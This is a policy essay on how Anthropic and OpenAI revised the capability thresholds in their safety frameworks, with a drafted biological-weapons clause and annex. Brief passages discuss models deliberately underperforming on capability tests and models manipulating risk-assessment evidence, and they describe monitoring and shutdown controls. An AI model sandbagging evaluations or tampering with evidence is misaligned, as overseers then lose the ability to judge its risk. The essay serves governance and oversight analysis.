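On May 26, 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old text in the table comes from version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the changelog lists no change to that text in version 3.2.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
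| Who is using it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| How much it must enable | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | All the work from design to deployment that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
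| Compared with what | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", which states an aim but cites no evidence. The company did not hide the change, since its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the new wording, but the report was published in August, when the wording had already been in force for more than two months.

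The change both loosened and tightened the threshold. A model that greatly helped a team build a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but could not replace a leading specialist, would have crossed only the old threshold. A model that could replace such a specialist in building a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would cross only the new one. Under the rule above, a mixed change counts as loosening. The new wording is more exact about the team and the comparison, although "functionally substitute" still has no agreed test.

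Two weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic published the system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It also judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

The finding about uplift is very close to the old phrase "significantly help threat actors", so Mythos 5 may well have met that part of the old wording. It met the rest only if the help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing its judgment of Mythos 5 under both the old and new wording.

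Anthropic had little to gain directly by avoiding the threshold. Crossing it would have committed the company to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to share policy recommendations with governments. The policy recommends more expensive measures, such as security against state-level attackers, but does not require them. Still, Anthropic would have had to discuss in its next risk report whether it met that recommendation, which might have been embarrassing shortly after a major release.

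### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked persuasion among other risks. A model reached the top level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The April 2025 revision removed the category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI would handle persuasion by other means, including limiting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and wrote that many of the risks needed solutions from society as a whole.

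The announcement contains no test results on persuasion, so it doesn't show how close OpenAI's models were to the old levels. Independent critics disagreed about the removal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning unconvincing, arguing that society's need to act does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise harsh critique of the company, agrees with the removal but expresses some concern about models that manipulate or deceive people. OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its compliance framework, but without tiers.

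The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area where another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

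This clause allows loosening, but it is better drafted than a plain right to amend because OpenAI stated the conditions before it had a reason to use the clause. The public announcement also gives outsiders a chance to object. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the clause but expresses doubt that the company will stay more protective than its competitor.

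A less visible change may have mattered more for accountability. According to the same critique, OpenAI promised in the first framework that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results, then ignored the promise. The new framework provides for outside testing only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and that it is feasible. OpenAI's list of twelve key changes doesn't mention the dropped promise.

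### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of models with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". The April 2025 text did not contain that standard. It described security controls for the High level in an appendix and left those for Critical to be written later. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

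On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but did not stop all development. It also began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

Whether the framework required a complete halt depends on what OpenAI should assume by default when it cannot tell whether a model has reached Critical. The rule applies to models that have reached Critical, and OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework calls for extra safeguards during development. But in the past, OpenAI has assumed that a model has crossed any threshold it cannot rule out, and under that practice the framework required an immediate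 halt.

Even then, the halt might have been short, because it ends when OpenAI has specified the standard, and a company can write a specification quickly. OpenAI also has a separate duty to have adequate safeguards during development, but its own leaders decide what is adequate, on the advice of an internal group that they appoint. A firmer rule would end the halt only once the safeguards were in place and somebody outside the company had tested them.

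On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It had paused some training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned training run of one kind, and had not resumed many other tasks involving Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

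On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity and described the safeguards it would require. Two days later, the company began a restricted release. OpenAI had expected to finish updating its April 2025 framework before a model reached Critical, but it was still using that version when it classified Astra.

OpenAI deserves some credit here. It kept the old threshold and declared that its own model had crossed it, shortly before a major launch. It could have argued the opposite by citing Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets. (The threshold has two alternative tests. OpenAI's description of Astra matches the one about finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.)

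But the company had left itself free to decide later which safeguards crossing the threshold would require. By the time it described them, it knew what Astra could do and which safeguards it could practically install. If it had set them in April 2025, it might have chosen the wrong ones, because nobody had yet built a model of this kind. It could still have set a minimum then, such as outside testing of the safeguards before any release.

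OpenAI appears not to have published a finished rewrite by early December. On November 18 it published new safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. In research, a control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, which an outsider with access could check by timing it. Abdullahi wrote in August, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made the emergency safeguards permanent. OpenAI can drop such measures without amending its framework unless it writes them into it.

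### The answers side by side

| Change | New evidence cited? | Old text about to bind? | Direction | Would the next model have met the old wording? | Outside review first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 | No, only an argument | Yes, within eight days | Looser | Yes, on the precautionary default | Unknown |
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 activated | Yes, it could no longer rule out the threshold | Yes | Tighter | Unknown; Anthropic had not decided | Unknown |
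| Anthropic, February 2026: pause commitment dropped | No, a forecast about competitors | Unknown | Looser | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, February 2026: lower AI research threshold dropped | No | Probably | Looser | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, May 2026: novel-weapons threshold reworded | No | Probably | Mixed, so looser under the rule | Unknown, but quite possible | Unknown |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion removed | No | Unknown | Looser | Unknown | Unnamed outsiders contributed |
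| OpenAI, April 2025: clause on competitors | No, only an argument | Probably | Allows loosening | Unknown | Unnamed outsiders contributed |
| OpenAI, August–September 2026: Astra named Critical | Yes, new tests and expert assessments | Yes | Threshold unchanged; safeguards set afterwards | Yes, by OpenAI's own judgment | Outsiders tested the model; review of the safeguards unknown |

The fourth answer in the first row concerns the model that triggered the security standard, because the threshold itself did not change. The clause on competitors includes "probably" because OpenAI announced two months later that its models were approaching the High level in biology.

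Anthropic and OpenAI both cited new evidence when they strengthened safeguards. When they loosened the wording of their policies, they mostly offered arguments. Some of these arguments are good, but unlike test results, they aren't tied to a particular date, so a company can produce one at any time.

The last column has the least information, although it would be the easiest for a company to fill in. Outsiders sometimes examine these decisions later. In October, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low. Such a review can improve the next report, but it comes too late to stop a threshold from changing.

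### Why timing alone does not prove evasion

A company that wants to avoid an obligation will change its threshold shortly before a model crosses it, but an honest company will often do the same, because staff find a threshold's flaws when they try to apply it to a real model. Anthropic's July change came from asking whether a particular pattern of progress should count, a question that hardly mattered while AI contributed little to research.

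When revisions are frequent, a model release can also closely follow one by chance. Anthropic put versions 3.0 to 3.4 into force between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Of the 134 days between those dates, 56 fell within two weeks after a revision, so a model released on a random day in that period would have had about a 42 percent chance of following a revision as closely as Mythos 5 did. If we count only the revisions that altered a threshold, the chance is still about 31 percent.

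The invented figures below show how much each answer might shift the odds that a change was an evasion. They start from even odds and treat the answers as independent. Each answer multiplies the odds by the chance of getting that answer if the change was an evasion, divided by the chance if it was not.

| What an outsider learns | Chance of this if the developer is evading | Chance of this if it is correcting an error | Probability of evasion |
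|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| The change came just before a release | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| It loosened the threshold | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| The next model would have crossed the old threshold | 90% | 40% | 89% |
| Or: the next model would have stayed below it | 10% | 60% | 38% |

The timing of the change raises suspicion here from 50 to 67 percent, which justifies asking more questions but is far from proof. Learning how the next model would have fared under the old wording can raise it to 89 percent or lower it to 38 percent.

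Arguments about a company's character are even harder to settle. According to thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin counts version 3.0 among several decisions that make him doubt Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds by citing decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos, and points out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for any of them.

An investigator with access to internal records could better judge whether a change was justified. If Anthropic had drafted the new weapons threshold before it had any test results for Mythos 5, evasion would be much less likely. If the first draft came the day after a worrying result, the company would have more to explain. The public could learn nearly as much if developers published each model's result under both the old and new wording.

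Anthropic already keeps a record like this for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, with their original wording and dates. According to one entry, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for finding jailbreaks, with a deadline of January 1, 2027, and met it on October 6. A similar archive for thresholds would need only one more column, for the model that came next.

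## Combining a general duty with test results that can be revised

A drafter can combine three things in one clause: a general duty that stays in force, an annex of precise indicators that is easier to amend, and a default that requires safeguards whenever the indicators are unclear. The duty still applies if the tests miss something, and the indicators give outsiders something to check. Without the default, a developer could treat every unclear result as permission to release.

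US pesticide law has worked roughly this way since 1996. It sets numerical limits under a broad duty and applies a default safety margin for many risks to children.

The drafter also has to decide how far a developer may rely on a reassuring test result. If a low result always proves compliance, the developer can ignore other signs of danger, but if it proves nothing, precise indicators give the developer no certainty. A reasonable compromise is to accept a low result as proof of compliance unless the developer knows of evidence to the contrary.

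### Why a test can rule out a capability without proving it

Many indicators test for something an attacker would need but that would not be enough on its own, so a failed test can be better evidence than a passed one, as with the virology exams described earlier. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls this a "weird one-directionality". Such tests are still useful because, according to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, they are much cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory studies and can help rule capabilities out.

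The invented figures below show how this works. They assume that a model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous before the test.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy exam | 98% | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| Easy exam, if more dangerous models underperform | 80% | 60% | 33% | 57% |
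| Hard laboratory trial | 70% | 5% | 24% | 93% |

In the top row, if 100 dangerous models and 100 harmless ones take the exam, 2 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones fail. So 2 of the 42 models that fail are dangerous, or about 5 percent.

In the earlier worked example, safeguards cost 20 and prevent a harm of 100, so dropping them makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 20 percent. In the table, the chance falls that low only when a model does its best on the easy exam and fails. The hard trial is much better at proving danger but worse at ruling it out. An annex therefore needs an easy exam to clear weak models and a hard trial to identify dangerous ones.

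The middle row shows how easily a test can become unable to rule out a capability. A model may underperform deliberately, or testers may fail to bring out its full ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out specific harmful capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a test shows only the least a model can do. Safeguards therefore have to cover more ability than the model has demonstrated, and how much more is unknown. OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound.

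Taken literally, this would mean that no result could count as low. That seems too strict for a small model that fails simple questions even after experts have trained it on the subject. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists ways to reduce the danger of underestimating a model: using large enough samples, testing a version that doesn't need jailbreaking, trying foreseeable improvements such as extra training or tools, and checking whether the model is hiding its abilities.

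The default also determines who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will need to prove a model dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". A protective default places the burden on developers, as Miotti and Wasil propose. Ideally, Miotti and Wasil would also require developers to prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they acknowledge that nobody can do this in practice. A drafter should therefore make lifting the default conditional on evidence that somebody could actually produce.

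### Starting with principles and adding rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad principles for the most advanced AI, such as keeping risk acceptable, and probably add more specific rules over time. A requirement's specificity should depend on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the developer's interests match the public's.

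They conclude that capability thresholds should stay abstract for now because the risks are poorly understood, thresholds and tests are new, and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies also lack expertise that the companies have, so regulators should begin by overseeing the policies that companies write. Some requirements could already become rules, such as the categories of information that developers must report.

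This advice depends on close oversight. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to have investigative powers and to build expertise urgently, and they suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. California has so far adopted the flexibility without much of the oversight, since no agency has to approve a developer's thresholds.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that more rules might be better if any assumption is wrong. One is that regulators have limited expertise, which is less true of cyberattacks than it was in 2024, since AISI now builds some of the most demanding tests itself. Another is that developers' interests differ from the public's, though Schuett and colleagues are unsure which approach this favours. A company might interpret a principle too generously or game a precise rule, as Volkswagen did with diesel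 emissions. Placing a general duty above precise indicators offers some protection against both.

Requirements can also become less specific. US nuclear regulators started with detailed rules and began moving towards principles in the 1990s, because the rules seemed too burdensome and had not prevented major accidents. Schuett and colleagues note that those regulators initially knew more than the industry, which is not true of AI regulators.

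Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It dropped its preset tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or lead to too much caution. It now considers it too rigid to list the exact controls that future models will need. It hopes that its recommendations for the industry "will become increasingly specific over time", but gives no date or condition. An expiry date on an annex would at least force someone to reconsider how specific the annex could be.

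### Letting an agency act only on listed violations

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for governments, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. One possible approach in it would let an agency act against a developer in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
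- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. There are several optional protections against overreach. One, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on these violations and not on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require the agency to go to court.

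With the agency limited in this way, the developer or the evaluator would still have to judge whether a risk is "significant", and the agency could do nothing if it disagreed with both. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further. It calls for a clearly defined procedure to restrict or pause deployment when a model poses substantial risks to public safety, as well as when a developer violates clear standards.

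The four violations do not include breaching the developer's own framework, although Anthropic separately proposes requiring developers to follow their frameworks. A legislature that adopted a protective default could make it a fifth violation to release a model without the default safeguards when its test result was not low. An agency could prove that violation without making its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic also proposes civil penalties that rise with a company's global revenue, which would be harder for a large developer to ignore than SB 53's fixed maximum.

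### A clause for biological weapons

The following clause could go into a developer's framework. The figures are invented.

> (1) We will take reasonable care to prevent our models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A low test result does not satisfy this duty if we know of evidence that contradicts it. (2) Before we release a model, an outside evaluator will test it under the annex, with its safeguards switched off. (3) Unless the result is low, we will release the model only with safeguards that reliably block such help, and we will not publish its weights. If the result is high, we will also wait until the evaluator has spent 30 days trying to get around the safeguards and has reported that it could not. (4) We may treat an unclear result as low only if a laboratory trial of this model, or of a more capable one, meets the annex's standard for a low result and the evaluator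 confirms in writing that it found no sign of the model underperforming. (5) An industry body will assign the evaluator from a public list. The evaluator may have no financial interest in us. It may publish its findings without our approval, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If no evaluator is available, the result counts as unclear. (6) We will publish any proposal to lift the default in (3), or to loosen this clause or its annex, at least 60 days before it takes effect, with all relevant test results. (7) The annex expires on December 31, 2027. Until we renew it, every new model's result counts as unclear. The annex sets the standards for an exam and a laboratory trial. The exam has 200 unpublished questions on practical virology, and at least 95 percent of the working virologists who take it must score above 40 percent. The exam result is low if the whole 95 percent interval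 for the model's score is below 40 percent. In the trial, untrained volunteers attempt a listed set of harmless laboratory tasks, half of them with the model. The trial result is low if the whole 95 percent interval is below ten extra successes per hundred attempts, and high if the whole interval is above ten. A high trial result overrides a low exam result. Any other result is unclear.

The sample procedure set out earlier could govern who approves changes. If a legislature enacted the general duty, the developer could not remove it by amending its own framework.

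The requirement about virologists is a way to check the exam itself. Nobody has a collection of dangerous models to test it on, so the evaluator gives it to people who could do the work. If many of them fail, a dangerous model might fail too, so a low score would be weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. People are an imperfect substitute for models, but this check is better than none.

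The annex counts extra successes per hundred attempts partly because a trial can test this measure with fewer people. Under the conditions of Hong and colleagues' trial, ruling out ten extra successes per hundred would take about 220 people per group, while ruling out a doubling of the success rate would take about 1,200. The trial's result would already have counted as low by this standard, because on the core sequence the group with AI had 1.4 fewer successes per hundred, with an approximate interval from 10 fewer to 7 more.

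The disadvantage is that a model could raise the success rate from 1 percent to 8 percent and still count as low. A drafter who thinks even a few extra successes could lead to a catastrophe should choose a smaller figure, though the default will then last longer.

### Three results under the clause

Suppose the evaluator tests three models. It gives the second and third a laboratory trial as well, with 120 people in each group.

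| | Clearly low | Unclear | Clearly high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 44 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Successes in the trial | No trial | 12 with the model, 7 without | 36 with the model, 8 without |
| Extra successes per hundred, with 95% interval | – | 4 (3 fewer to 11 more) | 23 (14 to 33 more) |
| What the developer must do | Nothing more, unless it knows of contrary evidence | Release only with safeguards and keep the weights private | The same, and wait for 30 days of outside attacks on the safeguards to fail |
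| What an outsider can check | The score, the tested version and who assigned the evaluator | Also the trial result, whether the safeguards are on and whether the weights are public | Also the dates and result of the outside attacks |

The first model's score is 22 percent, and the top of its interval is about 28 percent, well below the limit of 40. If an employee then finds that the model can answer most of the questions when connected to a specialist biology tool, the developer can no longer rely on the low result. But an outsider might not hear of the discovery, so the general duty still depends partly on whistleblowers and independent testing.

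The developer can release the second model with safeguards before anyone settles whether four extra successes per hundred reflect a real effect. If a trial with 240 people per group found the same success rates, the interval would run from about 1 fewer to 9 more successes per hundred. The developer could then propose lifting the default, provided the evaluator found no sign of underperformance.

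A high result delays the developer only about a month longer than an unclear one, which should reduce the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. The developer gains much more by turning an unclear result into a low one, so the limit for a low result has to be a number.

### Changes for cyberattacks and automated AI research

In biology, somebody has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* SecureBio expects the danger to emerge along a spectrum of uplift rather than at a single clear line. But a model can find and exploit a software flaw directly, so a cyber annex could count one completed attack on a realistic test network as a high result, without a trial involving volunteers. A failed attack should count as low only if the model also fails with better tools and a much larger budget. The annex should also list the network's defences.

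A cyber annex would also need the shorter, six-month term suggested earlier. METR's example framework from November 2025 has a cyber tier for models that solve half of the challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Five months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task of that length in AISI's set, so it had probably passed this tier. The default should also let vetted defenders use the model, since they need many of the same abilities as attackers to find flaws first.

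For automated AI research, no available test could give a low or high result with much confidence, so the duty and the default matter more. The clause would have to cover use inside the company, because the danger can arise before any release. Developers cannot test constantly, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, but a framework can name the events that require a new test. METR's example includes tests at each doubling of effective computing power, at each later phase of training, and before staff give a model new tools or use it for important internal work.

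Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with lighter safeguards. An annex could use the share of research tasks that models complete without human help as a warning sign. The default should then be something a company can maintain for years, such as keeping complete logs, requiring human approval for important changes and giving the evaluator access to both. A company would have a strong reason to resist a default that stopped its research after every unclear result.

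Anthropic also warns that models may already do much of the analysis behind risk assessments by the time they reach its threshold, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. The evaluator should therefore use logs that the models cannot edit and have people repeat some of the analysis.

### When the tests stay unclear

The protective default can be expensive because testing one model doesn't show that a stronger successor is safe. If each new model is more capable than the last, unclear results may become normal. In the worked example, the default costs less than releasing without safeguards only if models with unclear results have more than a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If the chance were 10 percent, safeguards on ten such models would cost 200 and prevent an expected harm of 100.

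A drafter can make the default less burdensome. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends strengthening safeguards as uplift increases and giving vetted researchers less restricted access under additional oversight. If these changes reduced the burden of safeguards from 20 to 8 without making them less effective, the default would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeded 8 percent.

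*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between Anthropic's two biological thresholds, based on how far a model removes the obstacles that stop an attacker. Light safeguards could apply at the lowest level and stronger ones at higher levels. Developers would then not need to apply the full safeguards to every model whose capabilities are uncertain, but each additional level would give developers and evaluators another boundary to dispute.

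Anthropic's experience is some evidence that a company can keep operating under a lasting default. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, has continued to release models, and now plans to maintain or improve those protections, which include exemptions for trusted users. But this doesn't show how much legitimate research the safeguards block, or how many researchers the exemptions help.

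### Indicators that rarely raise an alarm

A developer that wants a low result will prefer tests its model is likely to fail. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes companies making tests more difficult as newer models pass the old ones. This can be reasonable when every model passes the old test, but a harder test is usually worse at ruling out danger. Replacing an easy test with a hard one could turn unclear results into low ones without any change in the models.

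Such a replacement counts as loosening under the clause, so it requires 60 days' notice. The rule about virologists also prevents the developer from making the exam so hard that capable people fail it. The evaluator could also choose the questions, which would make it harder to prepare a model for them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends measuring gradual progress through milestones where possible. If the evaluator ran both the old and new tests for one round, outsiders could see whether a model's apparent ability had fallen only because the developer changed the test.

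Evidence that these measures work in AI is still lacking. The closest comparison is the scientific committee that advises on US air-quality limits. It has made the choice of evidence harder to bias but has also slowed the reviews.

### Too few independent reviewers

Anthropic's June proposal would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months after a law is enacted, although Anthropic acknowledges that no mature system of independent evaluation exists yet. It suggests licensing evaluators, paying them from government or pooled funds, and publishing ratings of their work. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, an agency could assign highly rated ones at random. Eventually, a government agency might do the evaluations itself.

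Anthropic offers no evidence that these measures would work for AI. Random assignment would do little if only two organisations were qualified, and strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave even fewer. Pooled funding should make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but they could still depend on the industry as a whole. AISI's work provides better evidence for government testing, at least for cyberattacks.

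Under the clause, a model's result counts as unclear if no evaluator is available, so the developer must keep safeguards on during a shortage. This gives large companies a reason to help fund more evaluators. The rule may be unfair to a smaller developer, which could wait months for a review while its larger competitors use the few qualified people. The body that assigns evaluators could reserve some of their time for smaller companies.
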